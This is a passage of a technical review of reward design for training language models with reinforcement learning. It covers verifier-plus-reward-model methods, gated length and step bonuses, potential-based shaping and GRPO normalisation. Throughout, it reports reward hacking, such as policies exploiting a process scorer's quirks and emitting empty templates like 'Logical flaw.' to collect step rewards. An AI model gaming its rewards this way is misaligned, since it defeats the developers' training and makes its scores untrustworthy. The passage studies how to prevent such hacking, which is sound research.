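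A related method replaces the learned reward model with a probability that the training system can already compute. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measure how likely the starting model would have been to write a response if it had seen only the request, without the constraints. A response that ignores the request should score low. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token and *v* the share of constraints that the response meets. Their method, CALIF, pays

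$$r=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ v+0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[v>0] & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

Before training, the starting model writes one answer to the full prompt and one to the request alone. The likelihoods of these answers set the floor ℓ₀ and the ceiling ℓ₁. If the floor is above the ceiling, CALIF gives no bonus on that prompt. The training prompts have at most five constraints, so meeting one more is worth at least 0.2, and the bonus of 0.1 cannot outweigh it.

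Above the ceiling, however, the likelihood score overturns the verdict, because even a response that meets every constraint gets no reward. The researchers added the ceiling because rewarding likelihood directly produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict. But the ceiling comes from a single random answer by the starting model, so a second answer from that model to the same request would exceed it about half the time. CALIF may therefore cancel the reward for some natural, useful responses that meet the constraints.

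Across five model configurations, training on the verifier alone raised average constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 27.0 to 44.9 but lowered response quality from 4.5 to 3.0. GPT-5.6 Sol judged quality on a scale of 1 to 10. With CALIF, quality was 4.6 and constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6, less than half the verifier-only gain. On three other instruction-following tests scored with rubrics, CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while verifier-only training did so in 14. The rubric results suggest that much of the verifier-only gain came from meeting constraints at the expense of the request.

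### Within both groups

HERO, the method by Tao and colleagues whose comparison of checkers appeared earlier, also grades the responses that the verifier rejects. It splits the responses to a prompt by verdict and rescales the reward model's scores within each group:

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha\,\dfrac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}+\epsilon} & \text{if rejected}\\[2ex] (1-\beta)+2\beta\,\dfrac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}+\epsilon} & \text{if accepted}\end{cases}$$

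Here *s* is the response's score, *s*_min and *s*_max are the lowest and highest scores among responses with the same verdict, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Rejected responses get rewards between −α and α, and accepted ones get rewards between 1 − β and 1 + β. The two ranges don't overlap as long as α + β is below 1. The experiments mostly used 0.05 or 0.1 for both α and β, which left a gap of at least 0.8.

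Suppose the verifier accepts one of four responses, and α and β are 0.05. The table compares HERO with a plain sum of the verdict and the reward-model score. The advantages come from the GRPO formula.

| Response | Verdict | Score | Advantage, plain sum | HERO reward | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepted | 4 | 0 | 0.95 | +1.73 |
| B | rejected | 8 | +1.41 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| C | rejected | 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
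| D | rejected | 2 | −1.41 | −0.05 | −0.70 |

The plain sum reinforces B, a rejected response, and neither reinforces nor discourages A. HERO reinforces A about as strongly as the verifier alone would, and it discourages B less than it discourages D. A receives the lowest reward in its band because it is the only response in its group, so the group's scores have no spread.

Rescaling discards the size of the differences between the reward model's scores. Two accepted responses end up with rewards of about 0.95 and 1.05 whether their scores differed by 10 points or by 0.1. If the scores were nearly equal, the difference between the rewards is mostly noise.

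HERO's second component could reduce this problem. It gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely:

$$w=w_{\min}+\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma_u-\bar\sigma)}}$$

σ_u is the standard deviation of the scores for the prompt, σ̄ is its running average over training, and *k* controls how sharply the weight changes. In the paper's formula, *w* multiplies the reward of every response to the prompt. But standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which *w* has scaled by the same amount, so the weight cancels out. It can affect training only if the code applies it after that division or omits the division. Tao and colleagues call the step "advantage reweighting", which suggests that they applied it afterwards. Without it, HERO's average on the easy-to-verify tests was 60.8% instead of 62.0%.

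#### Results

The main experiments started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, after brief fine-tuning on its own correct solutions. Each training set had 2,000 mathematics problems. The easy-to-verify average covers four tests that a program can mark. The hard-to-verify average covers HardVerify-Math and TextBookReasoning, for which GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer.

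| Training problems | Tests | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

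HERO had the highest average in every row. Its lead was smallest after training on hard-to-verify problems, where the verifier accepted few responses and there was little for the bands to separate. At best, HERO ranks a wrongly rejected answer first among the rejected responses, so that answer gets a positive advantage if the verifier accepts no response in the group.

HERO's grading did not lower the verifier's pass rate in the run on easy-to-verify problems. After 300 steps, the average verifier reward was about 0.63 with the verifier alone and between 0.75 and 0.78 with HERO. HERO also exceeded 80% accuracy on MATH500 within 30 steps, while the verifier-only run took about 300 steps to reach that level.

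The results with OctoThinker-8B, a weaker starting model, are less uniform. After training on easy-to-verify problems, HERO averaged 40.1% on the easy-to-verify tests, compared with 38.1% for the reward model and 37.6% for the verifier. On HardVerify-Math it scored 28.4%, below both, and its lead in the hard-to-verify average came entirely from TextBookReasoning.

#### Bands against weighted sums

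Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen on weighted sums of the two signals. For the ablations, they report only the easy-to-verify average and the HardVerify-Math score. HERO's 73.2% in the next table is its HardVerify-Math score, while the 66.3% above is an average over two tests.

| Reward | Easy-to-verify average | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Sum, weight of 0.1 on the verifier | 57.6% | 60.2% |
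| Sum, weight of 0.5 | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Sum, weight of 0.9 | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The best sum did only about as well as the verifier alone. But the paper does not describe rescaling the scores before adding them, and raw scores that can rise by tens of points could outweigh the verifier even with a weight of 0.1 on the reward model. A sum that met the dominance condition would behave much like HERO. The comparison therefore supports keeping the verifier's order, but provides little evidence about whether bands work better than a sum that also keeps it.

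#### Which group to grade, and how finely

Grading the rejected responses helped more than grading the accepted ones:

| Graded group | Easy-to-verify average | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Accepted only | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| Rejected only | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Both | 62.0% | 73.2% |

Tao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of mistakes. In their account, a correct answer needs little further grading, but grading failures lets the policy learn that some are worse than others. Another possible reason is that the two bands supply a signal on different prompts. Grading rejected responses produces an update on prompts where every response fails, and the policy has most to learn from these. Grading accepted responses produces an update on prompts where every response passes.

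The size of the difference is uncertain. HardVerify-Math has 250 problems and each model answered them once, so the gap between 65.2% and 68.4% is eight problems. In the run with neither group graded, the reward should reduce to the verifier's verdict, apart from the prompt weight, yet that run scored 1.1 points higher on the easy-to-verify average than the verifier-only run in the main results. Differences of about a point may therefore reflect variation between training runs.

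The best band width depended on the training problems:

| Training problems | α and β | Easy-to-verify average | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 0.05 | 62.0% | 73.2% |
| Easy to verify | 0.1 | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| Easy to verify | 0.2 | 59.4% | 68.6% |
| Mixed | 0.05 | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| Mixed | 0.1 | 58.8% | 71.4% |
| Mixed | 0.2 | 58.1% | 69.6% |

A narrow band worked best where the verifier was reliable, and a somewhat wider band worked best where the verifier rejected many responses. The main results use the width that scored best on these same tests, so HERO's lead looks larger than it would if the width had been chosen in advance. At a width of 0.2, its lead over the verifier shrinks from 3.7 points to 1.1 on the easy-to-verify tests, but it is still 7.6 points on HardVerify-Math.

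Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one did not clearly help. The easy-to-verify average rose from 62.0% to 62.8%, but HardVerify-Math fell from 73.2% to 71.4%. The bands may limit how much a strong reward model can help as well as how much damage a weak one can do.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that HERO needs a reasonably accurate verifier, because a wrong verdict puts a response in the wrong band. The policy may still exploit the reward model's biases within a band, the settings need tuning, and running both scorers adds computation. All the experiments are in mathematics.

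### Only when every response fails

VeriGate, the fallback mentioned earlier, restricts the learned scorer further. It uses a process reward model, which scores reasoning steps, only when the verifier rejects every response to a prompt. Groups with mixed verdicts get ordinary GRPO updates, and groups in which every response passes get no reward-based update, because the policy already solves the problem.

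All-fail groups are common. *VeriGate* reports that, before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and that this fell to 39.9% after one pass through the data. On a harder set, DAPO-Math, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

When the step scorer takes over, each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the response:

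$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here *r*_{i,k} is the score of step *k* in response *i*, and *S*ᵢ is the number of steps. The mean c̄ and standard deviation σ(*c*) cover every step of every response to the prompt. Suppose two failed responses have step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for the first and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for the second. Summing the scores from each step to the end gives 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first response, and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. The resulting advantages are +1.86, +0.36 and −0.97 for the first response's steps, and +0.36, −0.64 and −0.97 for the second's. Training therefore reinforces the first two steps of the first response and discourages its last step.

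However, the sums create a bias towards length. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a later step can only add to the totals of the steps before it. In a response with ten mediocre steps that score 0.5 each, the first step has a total of 5, while in a response with three perfect steps it has a total of 3. A policy could therefore raise the advantages of its early steps by writing more steps.

*VeriGate* proves that the advantages stay the same if a trick multiplies the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same positive number, or adds the same constant to each. Ordinary GRPO has the same property when each response gets a single reward. The property does not protect against padding, which raises some totals more than others.

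#### Accuracy

The paper compares versions with and without the gate on six mathematics tests. The averages below give each test equal weight.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with the verifier alone | 24.8% |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, no gate | 10.0% |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
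| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Adding the gate to the simplest use of step scores raised the average by nearly 17 points, and VeriGate's finer allocation of credit added about one more. Always adding the verifier's reward to each step's score instead did not consistently improve results at any of the weights tested.

VeriGate's overall gain over GRPO is modest. The abstract's figures of about 20% and 12% for the two model sizes are averages of the relative improvements on each test. In percentage points, the gains are about 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger, which has seven billion parameters. About 70% of the smaller model's gain came from one test, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The larger model's gains on AIME and AMC amount to one more correct answer out of 30 and three more out of 83. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only the verifier, averaged 26.6% with the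 smaller model, 1.2 points below VeriGate.

#### Reward hacking

To test for hacking, the researchers trained on prompts that the small model still got wrong on every attempt after a first round of GRPO. They then scored the responses with the process reward model used in training and with Math-Shepherd, a separate one.

| Training | Training scorer | Math-Shepherd | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
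| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The first policy did very well with the scorer it had trained on and badly with the other, a clear sign that it had learned the first scorer's quirks. VeriGate's responses scored higher with the other scorer, Math-Shepherd. But they were correct no more often, and Math-Shepherd can be wrong, so its higher scores are only weak evidence of better reasoning.

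This experiment also provides little evidence about the gate. Nearly every group in it failed, so the step scorer determined the training signal almost all the time. The difference between the two policies must come mainly from how each method used the step scores.

Training on the hard prompts from MATH still helped on other problems. Average accuracy on the six tests was 14.9% with the verifier alone, 23.4% with the multiplied step scores and 24.7% with VeriGate. The policy that showed the clearest signs of hacking still gained far more than the policy trained on the verifier alone. A learned scorer can therefore be useful even while the policy exploits it, at least when the verifier provides almost no learning signal.

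*VeriGate* shows that the step scorer separates correct from incorrect solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems. Yet the gate relies on the scorer for the prompts that the policy finds hardest. A scorer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a fallback, and a developer would need to test it on all-fail groups.

### Only late in training

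A designer can also train with the verifier first and add the reward model later, as in DeepSeek-R1's two stages of reinforcement learning. The policy then learns to solve problems before it is trained on the reward model, which is easier to exploit. But the delay provides no protection once the reward model is active, unless the later reward also ranks the two signals.

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, tested gradual changes between two rewards on GSM8K, using a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The "hard" reward pays 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for a wrong one in the right format. The "continuous" reward combines closeness to the right answer, the predictability of the text, signs of reasoning such as length and step words, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. It is a handwritten formula, so the study offers only indirect evidence about learned reward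 models. The combined reward at step *t* is

$$R(t)=w(t)\,R_{\text{hard}}+(1-w(t))\,R_{\text{cont}}$$

The weight *w* changes linearly from 1 to 0, or from 0 to 1, between steps 50 and 150 of a 200-step run.

| Reward | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% | 0.862 |
| Continuous | 28% | 0.911 |
| Continuous, then hard | 33% | 0.755 |
| Hard, then continuous | 33% | 0.904 |

Stability here is 1/(1 + the variance of the reward), so a higher number means steadier rewards, whether or not the answers are right. Both schedules were less stable than the continuous reward. They reached their highest accuracy at step 4, the same step as the continuous reward and one step before the hard reward. These results do not support the conclusion in Sahoo's abstract that the schedules improve speed and stability over both pure rewards.

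The accuracy figures come from 100 test problems and one run per reward. With so few problems, the seven-point gap between the hard reward and the schedules could easily be due to chance. The two schedules scored the same, so the study provides no evidence that the order in time matters.

A schedule of this kind can also let the continuous reward overturn the verifier's verdict. On the hard reward, a correct answer earns 0.8 more than a well-formatted wrong one. If the continuous reward can differ by up to 1 between responses, the correct answer is certain to stay ahead only while 0.8*w* exceeds 1 − *w*, where *w* is the hard reward's weight. This requires *w* to be above about 0.56. The schedule that starts with the hard reward falls below that weight near step 94 and gives the hard reward no weight for the last 50 steps. In practice, the continuous reward also favours correct answers, so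 reversals would be rarer than this worst case suggests.

Stopping the shift at a weight that satisfies the dominance condition would avoid the problem. Another option is to keep the signals in separate training runs. Tsymboi and colleagues trained three copies of one model, one with the threshold reward for instruction following, one with a verifier for calling software tools, and one with a reward model for general requests. They then merged the copies by interpolating their parameters.

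They chose to merge specialist models after trying to train one model on all three kinds of task at once. In one series with an eight-billion-parameter model, joint training on the two tasks with verifiers raised instruction following from 73.1% to 80.1% but lowered tool use from 61.2% to 54.5%. Adding the general reward model restored tool use, but instruction following fell to 68.7%, below its starting score. Merging lost much less performance. On the test built from company traffic, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.0 before reinforcement learning, the specialist for general requests scored 70.7, and the merged model scored 69.6.

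## How can bonuses for length, style and intermediate steps be kept subordinate?

A shaping term is usually much easier to earn than the main reward. A model can learn to stay within a length limit long before it learns to solve harder problems, so it tends to learn to earn the bonus first, even if the bonus has a smaller weight. If the bonus conflicts with the task, the model gets worse at the task during this period and may not fully recover.

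### Lowering the weight of a length bonus

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, measured the conflict between length and correctness rewards on competition mathematics. The study gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a separate bonus for any response of at most 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and equal weights on the two rewards, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell.

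They then varied the weight of the bonus on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a larger reasoning model. Before this training, the model answered 55.4% of AIME problems correctly, and 85.6% of its responses exceeded the limit. The table gives AIME accuracy after 500 steps, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets. GDPO, the researchers' variant of GRPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them. The gated bonus applies only to correct answers.

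| Length weight | Plain bonus, GRPO | Plain bonus, GDPO | Gated bonus, GRPO | Gated bonus, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

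With the plain bonus, cutting the weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Accuracy stayed below the original model's at every weight.

Any weight below 1 satisfies the dominance condition, but a policy that is correct less often can still earn a higher average reward. Suppose that long reasoning solves 60% of problems but always exceeds the length limit, while short reasoning solves 40% and always stays within it. With a length weight of *w*, long reasoning earns 0.6 on average and short reasoning earns 0.4 + *w*. Short reasoning therefore earns more at any weight above 0.2, which includes all four weights that Liu and colleagues tried.

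GRPO's normalisation adds a second problem, as in the first section's example of two failing responses. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, so normalisation cancels out the length term's weight.

### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

The gate changed behaviour much more than the lower weights did. It removes the length signal from groups where every answer is wrong and reduces the reward for short reasoning on hard problems. In the invented example, short reasoning now earns 0.4(1 + *w*), so it beats long reasoning only when *w* is above 0.5.

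Liu and colleagues' results are too weak to support their claim that a condition of this kind forces the model to maximise the more important reward first and "completely" removes the problem. The correctness reward still dipped slightly early in training. With GRPO and a weight of 1.0, AIME accuracy with the gated bonus was 53.3%, two points below the original model. Average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 68.3% with or without the gate.

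Even with the gate, reducing the bonus's weight from 1.0 to 0.25 raised GRPO's accuracy from 53.3% to 56.8%. Some of that gain may be noise, but it suggests that the gate had not made length fully subordinate to accuracy. With GRPO, a plain bonus at a weight of 0.25 matched the 53.3% accuracy of the gated bonus at full weight, and only 4.9% of responses exceeded the length limit, compared with 29.2% for the gated bonus.

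The gate worked better with GDPO, which reached 57.7% accuracy at three of the four weights. That is 2.3 points above the original model, or about 11 more correct responses out of 480 (16 for each of 30 problems). The paper reports only one result per setting, so it is safer to conclude that accuracy held steady than that it improved.

At a weight of 1.0, the gate raised the share of AIME responses over the length limit from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO. The average across the five tests rose from 0.9% to 10.7% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 4.9% with GDPO. Both averages are still far below the original model's 54.2%. Some of the long responses are probably wrong answers, because the gate removes any reward for keeping those short. Long wrong answers waste computation but do users little other harm.

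An easy bonus does less harm if the task requires the behaviour it rewards. Code has to run before it can pass a test, so a bonus for running without errors competes with correctness less than a length limit does. Liu and colleagues added such a bonus in a programming experiment and gave it whether or not the code solved the problem. With GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests, one of four problem sets. The share of tests passed fell on all four, by 3.3 percentage points on one and by less than two on the others. With GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four.

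### Potential-based shaping

A gate still changes which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that does not. The designer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every situation the learner can be in. A move from situation *s* to situation *s′* then earns

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. For a language model, a situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, and Yang and colleagues note that nearly all training systems set γ to 1. The bonus is then just the change in potential. A natural choice for Φ is an estimate of the chance that the partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

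Added up over a whole response, the bonuses cancel. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign, when the model reaches that point, and once with a minus sign, when it moves on:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of every finished response is 0, the total shaping reward is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the prompt. Every policy's expected reward on that prompt shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

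Suppose two responses each take three steps. Response A is correct. Response B looks more promising throughout but ends with a wrong answer.

| Point reached | Potential, A | Bonus, A | Potential, B | Bonus, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.2 | | 0.2 | |
| Step 1 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Step 2 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Step 3, finished | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Total | | −0.2 | | −0.2 |

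With a verifier reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, the totals are 0.8 and −0.2, so the gap is still 1. Padding B with more steps at a potential of 0.9 would add nothing, because the potential would not change. If each intermediate step instead earned its potential as an ordinary bonus, A would receive 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 and B would receive 1.5. Two more padding steps would raise B to 3.3, above the 2.3 for A, the correct answer.

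The same cancellation stops an agent from going round in circles. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus on every lap. If the bonus is based on a potential, the agent loses as much reward by riding away from the goal as it gains by riding back. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task.

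The guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not cover a bonus on the finished response. If a polished answer earns 0.3 at the end, no later step takes the 0.3 back, so polished answers gain relative to plain ones. A designer who wants shorter or better-written answers wants to change which policy is best, which potential-based shaping by definition cannot do. Potential-based shaping suits bonuses for intermediate steps, where the designer only wants to help the policy find correct answers.

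Even there, standard GRPO cannot use it, because adding −0.2 to every response's reward leaves the advantages unchanged. The algorithm has to credit each step with the rewards from that step onwards, as VeriGate does. Each step's credit is then the verifier's reward minus the potential just before the step, which gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for A's three steps and −0.2, −0.6 and −0.9 for B's. B's last step is discouraged most because it turned a promising position into a wrong answer.

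This makes the training signal less noisy if the potential is a good estimate, but it doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the potential subtracted at each step does not depend on which step the policy takes next. On a prompt that the policy never solves, the average update is still zero. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a related result for learners that keep estimates of future reward. Adding the bonuses leads to the same updates as starting the estimates at values based on the potential, and does not change the learner's goal.

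### Extending the guarantee to learned step scores

The scores of a process reward model generally don't have the form of a potential. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two earlier methods to convert such scores into bonuses with the same guarantee as potential-based ones. Both methods assume a verifier that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The first also assumes no discounting, and the second relies on complete responses and on each new line of text fully determining the next state.

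The first method, Generalized Reward Matching or GRM, subtracts the response's average step score from each step:

$$F'_t=F_t-\bar F$$

The adjusted scores add up to zero, so the total for the response is just the verifier's reward. As with potentials, the step scores have no effect on an algorithm that uses only this total.

An algorithm that credits each step with later rewards does use the adjusted step scores, but the guarantee about whole-response totals then offers less protection. Suppose nine steps have each scored +1, and the policy can finish with either a correct line that the model scores −1 or a wrong line that it scores +1. The correct finish lowers the average to 0.8, so its adjusted score is −1 − 0.8 = −1.8, and the verifier's reward of 1 raises its credit to −0.8. The wrong finish keeps the average at 1, so its credit is 0. Step-by-step credit therefore favours the wrong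 finish, even though the whole-response totals are still 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. A true potential avoids this because it depends only on the text already written, whereas GRM's average also depends on what comes next.

The second method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), adjusts process totals by comparing them with the highest one the policy has obtained. It raises the process total of every correct response to that level and caps the process total of a wrong response so that it always earns less than a correct one. If the highest total is 8, a correct response with a process total of 3 earns 8 + 1 = 9, and a wrong response with a process total of 8 earns 8. All correct responses therefore earn the same reward, while wrong ones keep their differences. The method requires knowing the highest total, which can only be estimated from the responses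 sampled during training.

Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on VersaPRM, an existing dataset of about 84,000 responses to 5,750 questions, in which every line of reasoning is labelled +1 or −1. They added each response's line scores to its verifier reward and checked which responses to each question had the highest total.

| Reward | Correct, highest total | Correct, lower total | Wrong, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
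|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step scores | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |

With the original scores, wrong answers made up about 30% of the responses with the highest total. A long, plausible argument for a wrong answer can easily score higher than a short correct one. The 44.8% figure includes correct responses that scored below other correct responses with more approved lines, so it is less worrying than it looks.

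The zeros for GRM and ADOPS follow from the formulas and would appear on any dataset. The experiment shows that raw step scores create an incentive to hack, but because Forbes and colleagues trained no model, it does not show that GRM or ADOPS helps a language model learn.

### Step rewards that depend on the outcome

A simpler method has been tested in training: pay for good reasoning only when the result is correct. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, do this for programming. Their reward is

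$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{tests}}+\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{tests}}=1]\;R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The format and test terms are each 0 or 1, and a program must pass every test to score 1 on the test term. A reward model scores the reasoning between 0 and 1. Its training data came from a larger language model, which wrote a chain of reasoning for each problem, then produced improved and deliberately damaged versions. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair.

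The seven-billion-parameter policy averaged 58.5% on four groups of programming tests, compared with 54.9% when trained with only the format and test rewards. The reward model behind this gain was fairly weak. Given 219 manually checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, it chose the sound one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gate limits the effect of such errors, since they only change the order of working programs.

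Fan and colleagues compared the gate with two looser rewards over the first 500 training steps. One added the reasoning score, and the other multiplied it by the share of tests passed. Both did worse than the gate on LiveCodeBench, and addition did worst. With addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while programming performance stagnated. With the gate, the score rose gradually and stayed moderate. However, addition gave the reasoning score the same maximum as the tests, so wrong code with perfect-looking reasoning could earn as much as correct code. The comparison doesn't show whether a smaller weight would have prevented the hacking.

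Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed comparison in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*. Their method, SCALF, trains a model to find bugs by writing an input on which a faulty program fails and predicting the correct output for that input. The model earns a reward of 1 for each part it gets right. A process reward model also scores its analysis, test design and output prediction. The table gives the number of fully successful tests on 437 tasks, calculated from the published percentages.

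| Reward for steps | Successful tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, standard GRPO | 110 | 25.17% |
| Always | 102 | 23.34% |
| If either part is correct | 105 | 24.03% |
| If both parts are correct | 121 | 27.69% |

Training with ungated step rewards gave worse results than training without step rewards. In one example of reward hacking, the policy kept the required headings but wrote only "Logical flaw." as its analysis and left the test design empty. The process reward model was trained on meaningful reasoning and could give such empty templates high scores.

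The version with the full gate leads standard GRPO by 11 tasks, which could be chance in a single training run. Its 19-task lead over the ungated version is stronger evidence. The comparison with standard GRPO also changes two things at once, because the gated version gives each step its own advantage and standard GRPO does not.

A third comparison agrees but is weak evidence. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, reward a mathematical proof for the quality of its reasoning. They report 45.65% accuracy when only correct answers can earn this reward, 41.30% with a softer gate and 39.13% with no gate. They trained on 105 of their 151 problems. If they tested on the other 46, the highest and lowest scores differ by only three problems.

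### Prompts the model never solves

A gate on the outcome withholds step rewards from failed attempts, where guidance would help most. Yang and colleagues point out that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with its length. If a problem takes 20 steps and the policy gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the problem in 1.2% of attempts. At 90% per step, it would solve the problem in 12% of attempts. But the gate gives no reward for getting more steps right until an attempt solves the whole problem.

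The experiments above probably understate this drawback, because a gate withholds fewer bonuses when the policy already succeeds fairly often. Before training, Gan and colleagues sampled eight responses to each task from a larger model and discarded the tasks on which all eight failed. DeepSeek-R1-7B solved more than half of the AIME problems before Liu and colleagues trained it.

This drawback matters less for length and style bonuses, which can wait for a correct answer because designers rarely need to make wrong answers shorter or better written. Step scores, however, are mainly meant to help the policy reach its first correct answers. VeriGate therefore reverses the condition and uses them only when every response fails, at the risk of training on a scorer's mistakes.

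Partial gates, a compromise between a strict gate and none, did poorly in both programming studies. In Fan and colleagues' study, rewarding intermediate steps in proportion to the tests passed did worse than a strict gate. In Gan and colleagues' study, the model solved only three more tasks with a gate that accepted either half of a bug-finding test than with no gate.

Gan and colleagues had slightly more success than with gated step rewards when they used a method that learns from near misses without the step scores. When the policy finds an input that exposes the bug but predicts the wrong output, the system runs a correct program to get the right output. A copy of the policy that sees this information acts as a teacher, and the policy learns to imitate the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on the same response. Adding this method to standard GRPO raised the number of successful tests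 from 110 to 124, and combining it with the gated step rewards gave 126. The method requires a program that can confirm that the input exposes the bug and supply the correct output, and it cannot help when the policy finds no such input.

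## Does the training algorithm preserve the order written into the reward?

The training algorithm only partly preserves the order. It updates the policy with advantages calculated from the rewards, so the order in the rewards matters only if the advantages keep it. GRPO's normalisation cannot reverse the order of two responses in the same group, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a trivial preference in one group count as much as a correct answer in another. Methods that normalise each reward separately can reverse the order of responses within a group.

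Liu and colleagues calculate their examples with the sample standard deviation, which divides by *G* − 1 instead of *G*, and the figures below use it too. For a group of eight, this makes every advantage about 6% smaller than the earlier formula would and changes nothing else.

### Small differences grow when the verdicts tie

HERO limits the reward model's adjustment to 0.05 above or below the verifier's score. Suppose the verifier rejects all four responses to a prompt and their rewards are evenly spread from −0.05 to 0.05. The standard deviation is about 0.043, so the advantages are −1.16, −0.39, +0.39 and +1.16. If the verifier instead accepts two of the four and the rewards are 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05, the standard deviation is 0.58 and the advantages are +0.95, +0.78, −0.78 and −0.95. A reward gap of 0.1 therefore becomes an advantage gap of 2.32 in the first group, but only 0.17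 between the two accepted responses in the second.

The reward model therefore has most influence where the verifier gives every response the same result. In a group of eight with evenly spread reward-model scores, the advantages of the best and worst rejected responses differ by 0.19 if the verifier accepts half the group, by 0.30 if it accepts one response, and by 2.86 if it accepts none.

Narrowing the band does not help in an all-rejected group, because the width appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each advantage and cancels out. A band of ±0.001 gives the same four advantages as a band of ±0.05. The width matters only in groups with mixed verdicts, where widening the band to ±0.2 raises the advantage gap between the two accepted responses from 0.17 to 0.64.

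Whether this does harm depends on how well the reward model ranks failures. Tao and colleagues checked their reward model during training by comparing accepted responses with rejected ones, which provides little evidence about how it ranks rejected responses against each other. Tied verdicts are also common. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, all eight responses fail about 66% of the time.

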